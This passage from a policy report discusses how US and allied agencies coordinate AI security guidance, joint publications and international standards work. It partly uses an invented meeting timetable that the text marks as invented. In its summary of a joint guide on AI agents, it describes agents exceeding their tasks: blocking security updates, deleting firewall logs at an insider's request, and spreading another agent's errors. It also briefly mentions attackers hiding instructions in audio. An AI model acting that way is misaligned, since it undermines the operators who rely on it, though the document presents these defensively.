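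Together the core and the three sector documents contain 18 sentences. Three self-contained documents would contain 30, because each would repeat the six general ones. The shared core is also easier to update, which matters more than the difference in length. If attackers start hiding instructions in audio files, NIST can change one sentence in the core, whereas with self-contained documents three agencies would have to notice the problem and revise their texts. The drawback is that each reader has to use two documents. A regulator can avoid this by reprinting the core sentences in its own guide, provided it marks them as NIST's and updates them when NIST does.

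### When a core is too vague to use

General advice can be too cautious to apply. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) says that participants at NIST's January workshop raised the need for consistent terms, worked use cases and specific, risk-based guidance. They also discussed the profile's stability over time. Specificity conflicts with stability because specific advice on a changing technology goes out of date sooner.

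The overlay outline partly supports the critics. All 11 of its sample controls add explanatory text, but none changes what the control requires, and only one fills in a blank. That one covers how often to scan for vulnerabilities, and it still leaves some of the timing to the organisation. NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them. This makes the overlay easy to adopt, but a small company can't learn from it the minimum it should do. The outline was only meant to show the format, so the full draft may be more definite.

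A reviewer can look for several signs of vagueness:

- two assessors examine the same system and disagree on whether it follows the recommendation
- words such as "appropriate" or "consider" carry the main instruction
- readers keep asking for an example of something that would fail
- sector agencies rewrite the recommendation completely instead of adding to it

Advice can remain vague even after it is moved into a sector document. The OCC writes that the intensity of a bank's controls "could increase" with the potential consequences of failure. An examiner cannot tell from that sentence whether a bank is wrong to leave its controls unchanged.

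A better remedy is a definite default that sectors may change for a stated reason. If the guidance says "Scan at least every 30 days, unless your sector's guidance sets another interval", a small firm knows how often to scan, and a utility can follow the interval set for its sector. The number should come from evidence, or at least from experienced practitioners, because readers tend to keep the default. If nobody can defend a number, giving a worked example is more honest than setting a default.

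### When sector documents drift apart

Sector documents may also start from a common core and gradually diverge. Their definitions of AI already differ. The Defense guide takes its definition of an AI system from a glossary for national security systems, the OCC uses the definition in federal law, and the Cyber AI Profile adopts none so that readers can apply it broadly. A borderline program, such as a spreadsheet that predicts staffing needs, could count as AI under one document and not another.

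Other signs are easier to find with a crosswalk. One is a difference between guides in a number or procedure that nobody can trace to consequences, environment or law. If a banking guide calls for testing an agent yearly and a health guide every three months, the difference may reflect patient safety, or the two committees may just have guessed differently. Another sign is a useful general idea that stays in the sector where it began. For example, advice to preserve operators' manual skills might help any organisation that hands an essential task to AI.

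Sector documents also diverge when they rely on different editions of the core guidance. The Defense guide draws on the 2023 version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is revising. NIST has the same problem with its overlay outline, which uses attack codes from the March 2025 taxonomy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is the draft of the taxonomy's next edition, which NIST intends as a common language for later standards and practice guides. If the new edition changes the codes, NIST will have to correct the overlays before or soon after it publishes them.

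Sector agencies can limit drift without giving up control of their texts. Each document should name the edition of the core it uses and mark every departure from it, with the reason. When the core changes, the agency needs to review only the marked passages and the sentences that changed. It should also send NIST any addition that passes the placement test for the core. DoD already acknowledges that its guide will have to stay consistent with related guidance from other DoD offices, though this depends on someone having the time to update it.

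At present, delay in the core probably causes more drift than disagreement does. The defence guide, the industrial principles and the OCC's framework all came out before NIST had finished either the Cyber AI Profile or the overlays, so they had no complete AI security core to build on. Waiting would also have been risky. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A regulator that has to publish now can write the general paragraphs it needs, label them as temporary, and replace them when NIST's version appears.

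## Writing one document together

When a regulator writes temporary paragraphs on AI security, somebody must later reconcile them with NIST's text. Agencies that need to advise the same readers at about the same time can avoid this by settling their differences before they publish. They can issue joint guidance, or one agency can write the document while the others send formal comments. They can also publish separately but agree on definitions and refer readers to one another's texts.

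### Joint, reviewed or separate

The agencies behind the imagined 180-day and 30-day rules could have settled their conflict before publishing, through either joint drafting or formal comments. If they had published separately, with the same definition of a prompt record and a link to each other's rule, readers would have spotted the conflict quickly but would still have had to deal with it themselves.

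| Choice | Speed | Authority | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Slowest, because any signatory can hold it up | Every signatory backs the whole text | One text and one set of terms |
| One agency's document, with formal comments | Faster, if the comment period has a fixed end | Only the lead agency backs it | One text, but readers may not know whether other agencies agree |
| Separate documents with shared definitions | Fastest, because nobody has to wait | Each agency speaks for its own field | Matching terms, but several texts to compare |

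Extra signatures on guidance help because readers tend to trust the agency they already deal with, which might be the NSA for a defence supplier and CISA for a water company. Either reader can adopt a jointly signed text without wondering whether its usual adviser disagrees, although the extra signatures give the text no more legal force. Formal comments can provide much of the same reassurance if the lead agency publishes its answers. Separate documents suit urgent warnings and agencies whose readers hardly overlap.

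Agencies can also combine these methods, as NIST's AI centre, the NSA and CISA did in their jointly written October 2026 document on incidents. They cite outcomes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and reconcile their term "control incident" with the legal definition of an incident. They explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

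### From agreed scope to shared revision

Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries jointly wrote a guide to AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) is listed first. CISA and the NSA signed for the United States, but NIST did not. The other signatories were the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

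Neither the guide nor the American announcements of it explain how the agencies drafted it. The results of some steps are visible in the finished text, but readers have to infer the others.

| Step | Documented or inferred? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agree scope and audience | Result documented | The guide has a section on both |
| Name a drafter | Inferred, probably Australia | Order of names, copyright and the NSA's wording |
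| Fix terms | Result documented | The guide defines agentic AI and its parts |
| Reuse existing references | Documented | Links throughout, and a list at the end |
| Clear the text | Inferred | No public account |
| Sign | Documented | Six named co-authors |
| Release | Documented | Announcements on 30 April and 1 May |
| Revise together | No evidence of a plan | No revision date or named maintainer |

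**Scope and audience.** The agencies limited the guide mainly to agents built on large language models. They wrote it for developers, vendors and operators, and began each set of recommendations with a note naming the readers who need it most. Developers need the design advice, for example, while vendors and operators may want it when they choose a product. Agreeing on such notes before drafting prevents many later arguments about what to include. For example, a paragraph on how to train a model does not belong in a chapter for operators.

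**Drafter.** Australia seems to have led the drafting. It holds the copyright, and the NSA announced that it "joins" the Australian centre in releasing the guide (NSA, 2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption* instead credits CISA with developing the guide in collaboration with the other agencies, but the copyright and the NSA's wording are better evidence. The agency that kept the master text may not have written every chapter. Naming that agency inside the cover would show readers where to send corrections.

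**Terms.** The agencies' references include the section of the U.S. Code that defines artificial intelligence, but the agencies wrote their own description of an agentic system as a model combined with tools, outside data, memory and a way of planning. It helps to settle such definitions first, because if the drafters change what "operator" means halfway through, somebody has to reread every sentence that contains the word.

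**References.** Linking to existing guidance saves drafting time and leaves updates to whoever publishes it. But the guide links to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework without naming an edition, so once NIST revises the framework, readers may find advice there that the six agencies never reviewed.

**Clearance.** Technical managers, lawyers and press officers in each agency probably all had to approve the text, and some parent departments may have wanted to see it too. If six agencies each took two weeks and reviewed the draft one after another, a single round would take twelve weeks. Reviewing it at the same time would take two weeks, plus the time needed to reconcile their edits. But every substantive change made for one agency has to go back to the other five, so it helps to set a date after which only factual errors can reopen the text.

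**Signature.** The NSA describes the other partners as "co-sealing" the document, meaning they put their official seals on it. A seal shows that an agency endorses the text, but not how much of it the agency wrote. NIST's missing seal is even harder to interpret, because NIST may have commented informally or may not have been asked to. It may be absent because it mostly writes standards and guidelines, whereas the six signatories all help defend networks against attackers.

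**Release.** The NSA announced the guide on 30 April and CISA (2026) announced it the next morning. The gap is trivial, but both announcements also differ slightly from the guide. CISA spells out "Artificial Intelligence" in the title, so an inventory that relies on exact titles could list the guide twice. The NSA presents managing third-party components as a separate group of recommendations, while the guide includes it under development. Approving one shared summary along with the guide would prevent these differences.

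### What the agents guide adds to NIST's work

The six agencies sort the risks of AI agents into five categories:

- privilege risks: an agent has more access than its task requires, so an attacker who takes it over gains that access too
- design and configuration risks: a system checks an agent's permissions only when it starts up, for example, and keeps relying on them after circumstances change
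- behaviour risks: an agent told to keep a server running might block security updates because they require a restart
- structural risks: one agent's mistake spreads to other agents that accept its output as true
- accountability risks: several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can work out which one caused it

The categories overlap. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs software patches also deletes firewall logs because a malicious insider asked it to. The agencies list this under behaviour, but the agent could do the damage only because it had too much access. If an organisation assigned each category to a different team, two teams could easily end up fixing the same fault, or each could assume that the other would.

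The most useful advice for coordination is to manage AI security within an organisation's existing cybersecurity framework. ASD's ACSC and its partners reason that AI systems are still software running on hardware and networks, and face many of the same threats as other software. A hospital that already reviews its employees' access to patient records can therefore extend the review to AI agents instead of starting a separate programme. The agencies acknowledge, however, that controls designed for people do not always work for agents.

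NIST did not sign the guide, but the guide directs readers to three NIST publications: the AI Risk Management Framework, the guidance on zero trust architecture and the Secure Software Development Framework. The agencies did not label their recommendations with the codes of NIST's controls or outcomes. A contractor that has to show which controls it has applied must therefore match the recommendations to the controls itself, at least until NIST finishes its overlays for agents.

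Of the guide's recommendations, those on agent identity could most easily conflict with NIST's later advice. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, with unique keys or certificates. They also want agents to authenticate whenever they contact one another or a service, and to provide fresh proof before every privileged request. NIST's consultation on agent identity had closed only four weeks earlier. If NIST eventually prefers a different method, developers who followed the guide may have to rebuild part of their systems.

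Delaying the whole guide for a NIST project with no end date would have been unreasonable, but the agencies could have marked the identity section as provisional and said they would review it once NIST published its design. NIST can still reduce the risk by comparing its draft with the guide and explaining any differences, perhaps through its agent initiative.

### The Joint Task Force of 2009

NIST, the Department of Defense and the intelligence community had a harder problem in the 2000s, because each had its own security rules for government computers. GAO's *Information Security* (2010) found that Defense and NIST had separate catalogues of security controls that covered similar subjects in different formats. Agencies could not easily interpret one another's assessments, so they sometimes retested systems that another agency had already approved.

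The effort to fix this began in 2006, when the chief information officers of the Defense Department and the intelligence community started to align their own approval processes. By July 2008 their staff were working on six documents that mirrored NIST publications. At a conference in spring 2009, the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) and its members agreed to use NIST's documents as the basis instead. In April 2009 the agencies formed the Joint Task Force Transformation Initiative, with NIST leading.

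The task force took four months from its founding to finish its common catalogue, the third revision of SP 800-53. This was fast, partly because of the preparation of the previous three years. The draft was open for public comment until 1 July, according to NIST (2009), and the final version came out that August. Route Fifty's *NIST releases 'historic' final version of Special Publication 800-53* (2009) described it as the first set of controls for all government information systems.

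#### Two authorities and one text

By law, NIST's standards and guidelines could not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems expressly approved. The task force solved this by having NIST publish the catalogue and the CNSS apply it to national security systems. The CNSS did so, with some amendments, in Instruction 1253, issued in October 2009. Both sides kept their legal powers and could still add their own requirements.

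The agencies also agreed on who would write the texts and who would approve them. NIST's catalogue, *Recommended Security Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2009), names Ron Ross of NIST as project leader and lists a leadership team of senior officials from NIST, Defense, the intelligence community and the CNSS, which reviewed and approved the texts. The listed working group had only 12 members, six from NIST and six from contractors and research organisations such as MITRE. A group that small can debate individual sentences in one room, which is hard with a representative from every interested office.

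#### Why it worked

Every participant had something to gain. Route Fifty's *Evolving guidelines seek to harmonize IT security for government systems* (2010) reported hopes that agencies would accept one another's security approvals and that vendors could build to a single set of requirements. In April 2010, the CNSS published a revised glossary that aligned the terms used by Defense, intelligence and civilian agencies.

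Starting from NIST's text also avoided much negotiation. The task force changed little in NIST's guide to managing the risks of computer systems because its members found that their own rules already contained the same ideas. They concentrated on additions where the national security side had special knowledge, including stronger controls on how information flows between systems. They first took up the issues they could readily agree on and left the harder ones for later revisions.

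Officials told GAO that strong leadership and informality had been essential. The task force had no written charter, and its leader said formal management would have been difficult to introduce before the group had produced anything. GAO agreed that the lack of documented processes had not significantly hindered the work so far, but recommended that the agencies consider recording roles, needs and progress in case staff or priorities changed. Both views are reasonable, since informality probably suits a small group whose members trust one another and a written agreement helps their successors.

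As evidence of success, the officials mostly cited the number of documents published, which does not show whether agencies stopped repeating one another's tests. Two of the five planned publications had already slipped from August 2010 to early 2011, and one of them, on risk assessment, was not final until September 2012. The Defense Department expected to revise its approval process in early 2011 but issued the new version in March 2014. Agencies took far less time to agree on the text than to change thousands of systems to match it.

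#### What stayed separate

NIST and the CNSS kept different methods for deciding how much protection a system needs. Both rate the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. NIST uses the highest of the three ratings for the whole system, which gives three possible levels. The CNSS keeps the ratings separate, which gives 27 possible combinations. A public database that must never go offline but contains no secrets would be a high-impact system under NIST's rule, while the CNSS would rate only its availability as high.

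NIST considered its method easier and more cautious, while the CNSS thought its own required less adjustment afterwards. The choice affects cost, because a higher rating brings more controls. The lists of controls for high-impact systems also differed. GAO counted 397 controls and subcontrols on the national security list, including 326 of the 328 on the civilian list. Eleven controls for managing an organisation's whole security programme were compulsory for civilian agencies but optional for national security systems.

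CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) still sets separate rules for rating national security systems and choosing their controls. But both sides now draw on the same catalogue, so a contractor can compare the two lists item by item instead of translating between them, as it would have had to do before 2009.

The common approach survived several revisions. NIST (2013) announced that the same task force had written the fourth revision of the catalogue, and CNSS (2014) listed the five publications from the original plan as finished. Defense moved away from part of the arrangement in September 2025, when the Department of War (2025) announced its own Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, officials thought the old process relied too much on static checklists and manual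 work. Their complaint is more about how Defense approves systems than about the common catalogue, and the department's 2025 guide to AI still uses NIST's control names.

### Where joint documents go wrong

#### Vague compromise

Some wording in the agents guide may cover up a disagreement. The introduction tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The conclusion tells them to begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that they may take on riskier ones later, and other passages recommend human approval for high-stakes actions. A power company that already uses an agent for something important cannot tell from the guide whether to add safeguards or switch the agent off.

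The public documents don't show whether this came from a disagreement or just loose editing. Either way, the agencies would probably have caught it by asking a few intended readers what they would do after reading the draft. If the agencies do disagree, they can give one rule for organisations new to agents and another for those already using them, or state that they have not agreed. The Joint Task Force did something similar when it left the two rating methods in separate documents. A blended method might have looked more united but been impossible to apply.

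#### Slow clearance

The fifth revision of SP 800-53 shows how long clearance can take. NIST (2017) planned to release the first draft on 28 March 2017 but delayed it for internal review. Federal News Network's *OMB's regulatory review is creating a backlog of cyber standards* reported that a later draft went to OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs in January 2019 and was still there nine months later. The public did not see that draft until March 2020, when NIST (2020) invited comments until 15 May.

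The delay spread because other documents depended on the catalogue. C4ISRNET's *Many government cybersecurity how-to manuals are delayed* (2019) reported Ross's estimate that it was holding up six more publications. One was an update to the contractor requirements in SP 800-171. NIST put that update on hold until the review ended, according to Inside Defense. The previous version of the requirements had affected more than 65,000 defence contractors.

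It is uncertain why the review took so long. NIST had spread privacy controls throughout the catalogue, which gave the OMB office a larger role, although Ross said that privacy made up less than 2 per cent of the text. Susan Dudley, who used to run the office, told Federal News Network that in her experience such a long review meant that agencies disagreed, but she was not involved in this one. If she was right, the agencies should have worked through their disagreement while drafting rather than at the final stage.

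Joint authors can reduce the risk by showing disputed passages to the eventual reviewers early. They should also check what else depends on the document. Moving a disputed chapter into a later supplement makes the advice less complete, but that may be worthwhile if it allows six other publications to come out.

#### No owner for updates

Each agency that signs a joint document may assume that another will keep it current. The agents guide names no maintainer and sets no review date, although the agencies expect the risks and the technology to keep changing. CISA invites comments through an anonymous survey but does not explain in its announcement whether they reach the Australian centre. The guide's licence lets anyone adapt the text with attribution, so any of the agencies could issue a new version. Readers could then have several versions and no way to tell which one all six agencies support.

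The signatories will also have to agree on vocabulary again. The two American agencies must now write "Super Intelligence", but their four foreign partners have no such instruction. A revised edition could define that term and the partners' term as equivalent on its first page, but someone has to propose this and all six signatories have to approve it.

NIST clearly owns SP 800-53, and it revised the catalogue in August 2025 after an executive order that year called for more secure software updates. Under its rule for late changes, NIST held back some useful suggestions from the final comment period in 2009 until the next major revision, because the public had not had a chance to review them. Joint authors could adapt both practices by letting one agency correct links and factual errors on its own, but sending any change to a recommendation back to all the signatories. They should also agree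 on what happens if a signatory no longer supports the text, since leaving its seal on an outdated recommendation may mislead readers more than having no joint document.

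## Preparing for international standards meetings and following them up

NIST, the NSA and CISA agreed on a definition of "control incident" for their joint document, but they may still have to defend it abroad. An international committee is writing a standard on how to report AI incidents. According to NIST's slide deck *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), NIST supplies the editor. If the committee settles on different categories, companies worldwide may build them into their software, and the three agencies will have to explain the difference or change their text. Federal rules therefore ask agencies to coordinate their views before taking part in standards work.

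### The Act and the circular

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own technical standards, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Agencies must also consult the bodies that write these standards, and take part in the work when this serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. An agency that chooses its own standard instead must report the reason each year. The *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025) counts 83 such government standards still in use, excluding those of the Department of Defense and NASA, which report theirs by category.

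OMB Circular A-119 (2016) sets the rules for federal participation in standards bodies. Only authorised staff may represent an agency at government expense. They may vote, chair committees and argue like any other member, but should avoid even the appearance of undue influence. Taking part does not commit the agency to endorsing the result. If a standards body is likely to finish a suitable standard in time, the agency should join that work, or at least monitor it, rather than develop its own.

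Each agency that uses standards appoints a senior official, its Standards Executive, to carry out the circular. This official sets up procedures to keep the agency's representatives from contradicting its established views, and consults other agencies to avoid contradicting theirs. Agencies that take part in the same standards work should coordinate on matters of "paramount importance" and present "a single, unified position" whenever feasible. If that isn't feasible, OMB asks for "a mutual recognition of differences".

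OMB does not define "paramount importance" or "mutual recognition". A definition that determines which failures a hospital reports is probably of paramount importance, while a punctuation error clearly is not. Mutual recognition could sensibly mean that each agency knows the other's position and reasons, and that neither presents its own view as the government's. Nobody can sue an agency for ignoring the circular, so compliance depends largely on how seriously the Standards Executives take it.

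### The interagency committee and its working groups

The Standards Executives meet at least three times a year in the Interagency Committee on Standards Policy (ICSP). NIST's director, or someone the director chooses, chairs the committee. Under the charter, which NIST publishes, two-thirds of the members present and voting must support a recommendation to the Secretary of Commerce on carrying out the circular, and dissenters may put their views on record. The committee is advisory and cannot, for example, make the FDA withdraw a comment on a draft standard.

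The committee's AI working group dates from April 2021. NIST's *A Report to Congress*, sent in March 2022, describes a survey conducted in the same period of federal agencies. Nearly all of the agencies considered AI relevant to their work, but their direct participation in AI standards was minimal. Some wanted to do more but lacked the resources. Several said their needs depended on their own operations, which made coordination difficult. The agencies consistently considered support from senior leaders necessary.

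The group is now called the Coordination Working Group for Super Intelligence (SI) Standards. NIST's *ICSP Coordination Working Group for Super Intelligence (SI) Standards (CWGSIS) Charter* tasks it with sharing and coordinating government positions on draft standards, by consensus and "where possible and practical". The group also looks for ways to align federal work with private-sector work. Its members are federal staff who have expertise or an interest in AI standards and the consent of their agency's Standards Executive. The group must meet at least three times a year, with NIST as secretariat. An older NIST list of working groups, labelled fiscal year 2023, names NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation as co-chairs.

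Some signs suggest that the group is active. NIST updated the charter page on 18 November 2026, seven weeks after the executive order on vocabulary. In March 2026, NIST named the group as one of its sources of advice on draft texts for standards bodies. But the charter does not require the group to publish minutes or agreed positions, so outsiders cannot tell how often it resolves disagreements.

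A separate group handles international cybersecurity standards. Unlike the AI group, it decides by vote, under the rules in NIST's *Charter for the Interagency International Cybersecurity Standardization Working Group (IICS WG)* (2024). A majority of the voting members must reply, and two-thirds of those who reply must agree. If the group had 30 voting members, 16 replies and 11 votes in favour would be enough. Large departments can hold several votes. In the charter's example, the Department of Defense, the NSA, the Defense Information Systems Agency and the Army could each be a member, so four of those 11 votes could come from one department.

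AI security concerns both the cybersecurity group and the AI group. For example, NIST contributes to ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on the security of AI systems, which belongs to an international committee on information security rather than the one on AI. Neither federal group's charter makes clear which of them should coordinate comments on it. An agency's network defenders could agree on one position in the cybersecurity group while its AI specialists agreed on another in the AI group. The two groups could avoid this by naming a single coordinator for each project that concerns both.

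### Who speaks for the United States

An agreed federal position carries different weight in different standards bodies.

| Body | Members | Who settles the American position | What agencies can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies | ANSI, through an advisory group | Join the advisory group and supply delegates |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Governments, with companies in a lesser role | State Department | Send views to State and join the delegation |
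| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | No formal members; individuals take part | Nobody | Send engineers to argue the technical case |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee on AI is SC 42. The American member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit organisation. ANSI relies on an advisory group to work out the American position. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), another private body, administers the group (ANSI, 2025).

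The undated membership list in INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* has about 40 participants. Five are federal: NIST, the NSA, the FDA and the Departments of State and Homeland Security. The others include Microsoft, Nvidia, the health provider Kaiser Permanente and the tractor maker John Deere. The officers listed in INCITS's *AI*, also undated, all come from companies. Even if the five agencies agree, they still have to persuade the companies. Once the group has decided on a position, American delegates are expected to support it, even if their own agency opposed it.

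ANSI also provides SC 42's secretariat, and Wael Diab is the committee's chair until the end of 2027, according to ISO. Diab is American, but a chair is supposed to be neutral, and the United States gets no extra vote. A project editor also works for the committee and must record what it agreed. If NIST wants to argue for particular wording in the incident standard, it should send someone other than the editor.

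The ITU is a United Nations agency in which governments are the main members. The State Department leads the American delegation and gathers views from other agencies and from companies. A federal position can therefore become the national position directly. This makes an unresolved dispute between agencies more damaging than at ISO. If State cannot get two departments to agree, its delegates may have to stay silent while other governments decide.

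Participants in the IETF, which writes the internet's technical protocols, speak for themselves, not for a country or employer. The chairs of its working groups judge whether there is "rough consensus" rather than counting votes. A statement signed by six agencies would have no formal standing, but one engineer with a good test result might change the outcome. Agencies can still agree privately on which problems their engineers should raise. Some protocols for AI agents come from outside formal standards bodies, as NIST points out. For those protocols, there may be no ballot to alert other agencies that a decision is near.

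### What the government wants from AI standards

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) is one of the two main statements of aims that agencies can work from. In it, NIST seeks standards that rest on sound science, reflect the needs of people in many countries and come from an open process. NIST also hopes that the work will strengthen international relationships. The 2023 executive order that called for the plan is no longer in force, but NIST reissued the plan in April 2025 with only "minor editorial updates" (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025).

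The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Departments of State and Commerce are to advocate "vigorously" in diplomatic and standards bodies for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The White House complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

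The two sets of aims coincide when the American proposal is also the best technically. They could conflict if a Chinese proposal were sound or an American one weak. Delegates need to know beforehand which set comes first, since other countries' experts will mostly want technical reasons.

The record of one meeting suggests that rivalry with China explains only part of what Americans do in SC 42. In October 2024, before the Action Plan, the committee agreed to hold ballots on six proposed projects. The United States objected to four, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Three of those four had proposed editors from India, and the other had one from China. The United Kingdom objected to three of the same four. The resolutions give no reasons for the objections.

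NIST also ranked topics by how urgently they need standards and how ready the science is. The top group includes terminology, testing methods, security and incident response. Measuring the energy use of AI models is in the middle group, and explaining a model's decisions and arranging how people work with AI are in the last. The ranking helps agencies decide where to send scarce staff. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) reports that SC 42 had 61 active projects in 2025, 17 of them new that year. In March 2026, NIST, the federal body most involved, listed contributions to 14 SC 42 projects or series of projects.

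SC 42 does not have to follow the American ranking. Three months after NIST put teamwork between people and AI systems in the last group of that ranking, the committee agreed to ballot a standard on it. The United States did not object, and NIST now contributes to the project. An agency may reasonably join work it considers premature, because otherwise less cautious people will write the text.

### One meeting cycle

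SC 42 holds a full meeting, or plenary, about every six months. Standards Australia (2025) hosted one in October 2025, and the next was in Singapore in April 2026 (Indiplomacy, 2026). About 250 people attend, half of them online. The committee has 49 participating members, which are expected to vote, and 26 observers.

Many of the formal decisions happen in ballots between meetings. A ballot on a new project normally lasts twelve weeks, as did all six in the October 2024 resolutions. Under the general ISO and IEC rules, a consultation on a committee draft usually lasts eight weeks. The later ballot on a draft international standard lasts twelve weeks, and a vote on the final draft, if there is one, lasts eight.

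The timetable below follows the incident-reporting standard, ISO/IEC 25870, through one cycle. The standard is a data schema, which lists the fields an incident report should contain and the format of each. The project is real and the ballot lengths are the usual ones, but the dates, the agencies' comments and the follow-up project are invented.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Official or recommended? |
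|---|---|---|
| 25 January | SC 42 opens an eight-week consultation on the committee draft | Official |
| 29 January | NIST identifies the agencies affected and names a coordinator | Recommended |
| 12 February | Agencies send comments to the coordinator, who circulates them | Recommended |
| 26 February | Agencies agree on a position, or record their differences | Official aim, recommended date |
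| 5 March | Agencies in the advisory group submit the agreed comments | Recommended date |
| 22 March | ANSI has submitted the American comments, and the consultation closes | Official |
| 12 April | The coordinator briefs federal delegates on fallback positions | Recommended |
| 19 to 23 April | SC 42 and its working groups meet | Official |
| 30 April | Delegates report decisions to all the agencies affected | Recommended |
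| 3 May | SC 42 opens a twelve-week ballot on a follow-up project | Official |
| 11 June | Agencies agree on what to recommend in the ballot | Official aim, recommended date |
| 26 July | The ballot closes | Official |

The agencies have less than five weeks to agree, because the advisory group needs time to discuss their comments with companies. Some comment periods are much shorter. JTC 1 circulated SC 42's 2025 business plan on 22 September and asked for comments by 13 October, three weeks later. The federal cybersecurity group's rules require two weeks' notice of a vote, which would have left one week for everything else. Groups that hold about three regular meetings a year have to do most of this work by email.

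#### Before the meeting

The coordinator starts by identifying the decisions on the agenda and noting the deadline and ballot type for each. Other agencies may not be able to read the drafts, because ISO requires a user account to view SC 42's working documents. If an affected agency has no one in the advisory group, the coordinator has to arrange access or describe the issue without copying the text.

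An inventory of federal guidance helps identify the agencies affected. For the incident schema, they would include CISA and the NSA, which helped write the October 2026 key practices, and the FDA, which receives reports of faulty medical devices. Bank supervisors are easier to miss. None is on the INCITS list, although SC 42 has a joint working group with ISO's committee on financial services. Some may take part through the separate American group for financial standards, so the coordinator should check with both.

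Agencies then send comments in a shared format that lists the clause, the problem, the wording they want and the reason. ISO's comment form has fields for the same information, so nobody has to copy it out again. The coordinator should also ask how much each comment matters to the agency. Otherwise, a strong objection from the FDA may look no more important than NIST's preference for a shorter sentence.

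Suppose the draft schema has a compulsory field called "attack method". CISA supports it because defenders want to know how an intruder got in. The FDA objects because there is no attacker when a model misreads a scan. The NSA worries that a detailed answer might reveal how a victim detected the intrusion. All three could accept a compulsory field for the type of incident (attack, uninstructed action, malfunction or misuse) and an optional field for technical details.

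The agencies might still disagree about near misses, in which an AI system fails but harms nobody. The FDA could want to include them because they give early warning, while CISA might fear that thousands of trivial reports would make the serious ones hard to find. If the agencies cannot settle this by 26 February, each should write down its position and reasons. They can then ask the committee to make near-miss reports optional, or leave the point out of their joint comments. The Standards Executives could take a vital dispute to their department heads and ultimately to the Super Intelligence Force, but a disagreement over a data field would rarely justify that.

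The agencies also need fallback positions, because the committee will probably change their wording. A short table is enough:

| Position | Wording on the type of incident |
|---|---|
| Preferred | A compulsory field with four types |
| Acceptable | An optional field with the same four types |
| Unacceptable | A definition that leaves out an agent's uninstructed actions |

The third row is meant to let the key practices keep using the term "control incident", which would be difficult if the standard excluded such actions. The table should also name an official who can approve exceptions to these limits during the meeting.

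Delegates may have no time to consult officials in Washington during a meeting. At the October 2024 meeting of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 near Paris, the working groups met during the week and the closing plenary ran from 13:00 to 18:00 on Friday (07:00 to 12:00 in Washington), according to the committee's timetable. The committee passed 34 resolutions at the meeting, so five hours would have allowed less than nine minutes for each. At a meeting in Singapore, the working day falls almost entirely during the Washington night.

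A good briefing for delegates also covers what other countries are likely to want. CISA and the NSA could ask the foreign agencies they have written joint guidance with, although those agencies may not control their countries' votes at ISO, just as American agencies don't control the US vote. The briefing should settle which terms delegates use too, because the committee's name, drafts and published standards all use "artificial intelligence". A comment that uses "Super Intelligence" without explanation could look like a proposal to change the subject of the standard.

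The federal comments become American comments only if the advisory group accepts them. A software company might object that four types of incident are too many, or that its customers already use a different list. Agency members should explain the reason for a comment and be ready to change it. The coordinator has to tell the other agencies about any large change before the meeting, or the FDA's delegate may arrive prepared to defend wording that is no longer in the comments.

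#### After the meeting

A useful meeting report fits on a page or two and goes out within a week. It lists what the committee decided, which points it postponed and when the next ballot opens. It should go to every agency that commented, including those that sent nobody to the meeting.

The coordinator then records what became of each comment. ISO's form has a column for the committee's response, but agencies should start their own record earlier. For example, the agencies might make 12 comments, of which 7 are included in the American submission and SC 42 accepts 4. ISO's form would show that 4 of 7 comments were accepted. Only the agencies' own record would show that 5 comments were dropped before submission, and whether the agencies or the advisory group dropped them.

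The Consumer Product Safety Commission already does something similar for voluntary standards. In one year it worked on standards for 88 products, product areas or hazards, according to a commission account that Reczek reproduces. Twice a year its staff publish a report that names the employee leading each activity and describes what staff did and what they expect to do next. The same format would suit AI standards, and publishing such a report would let a hospital or software firm see which federal employee to contact. Some entries would have to be brief, because ISO restricts what members may disclose about drafts.

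Each remaining task needs a named person and a date. If SC 42 accepts the optional field, someone at NIST should compare it with the key practices, and the FDA should check whether the schema can hold the information device makers already report. The agencies can start these comparisons immediately but should wait for the final standard before changing published guidance, because a later ballot may reverse the decision.

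Target dates help with planning, but they can change. In April 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) set a target publication date of 26 October 2026 for an amendment on AI terminology. Six months later the committee supported extending a related document on types of AI system by nine months, to 30 April 2027. An agency that needs the new terms could prepare its changes in advance and release them when the standard is published.

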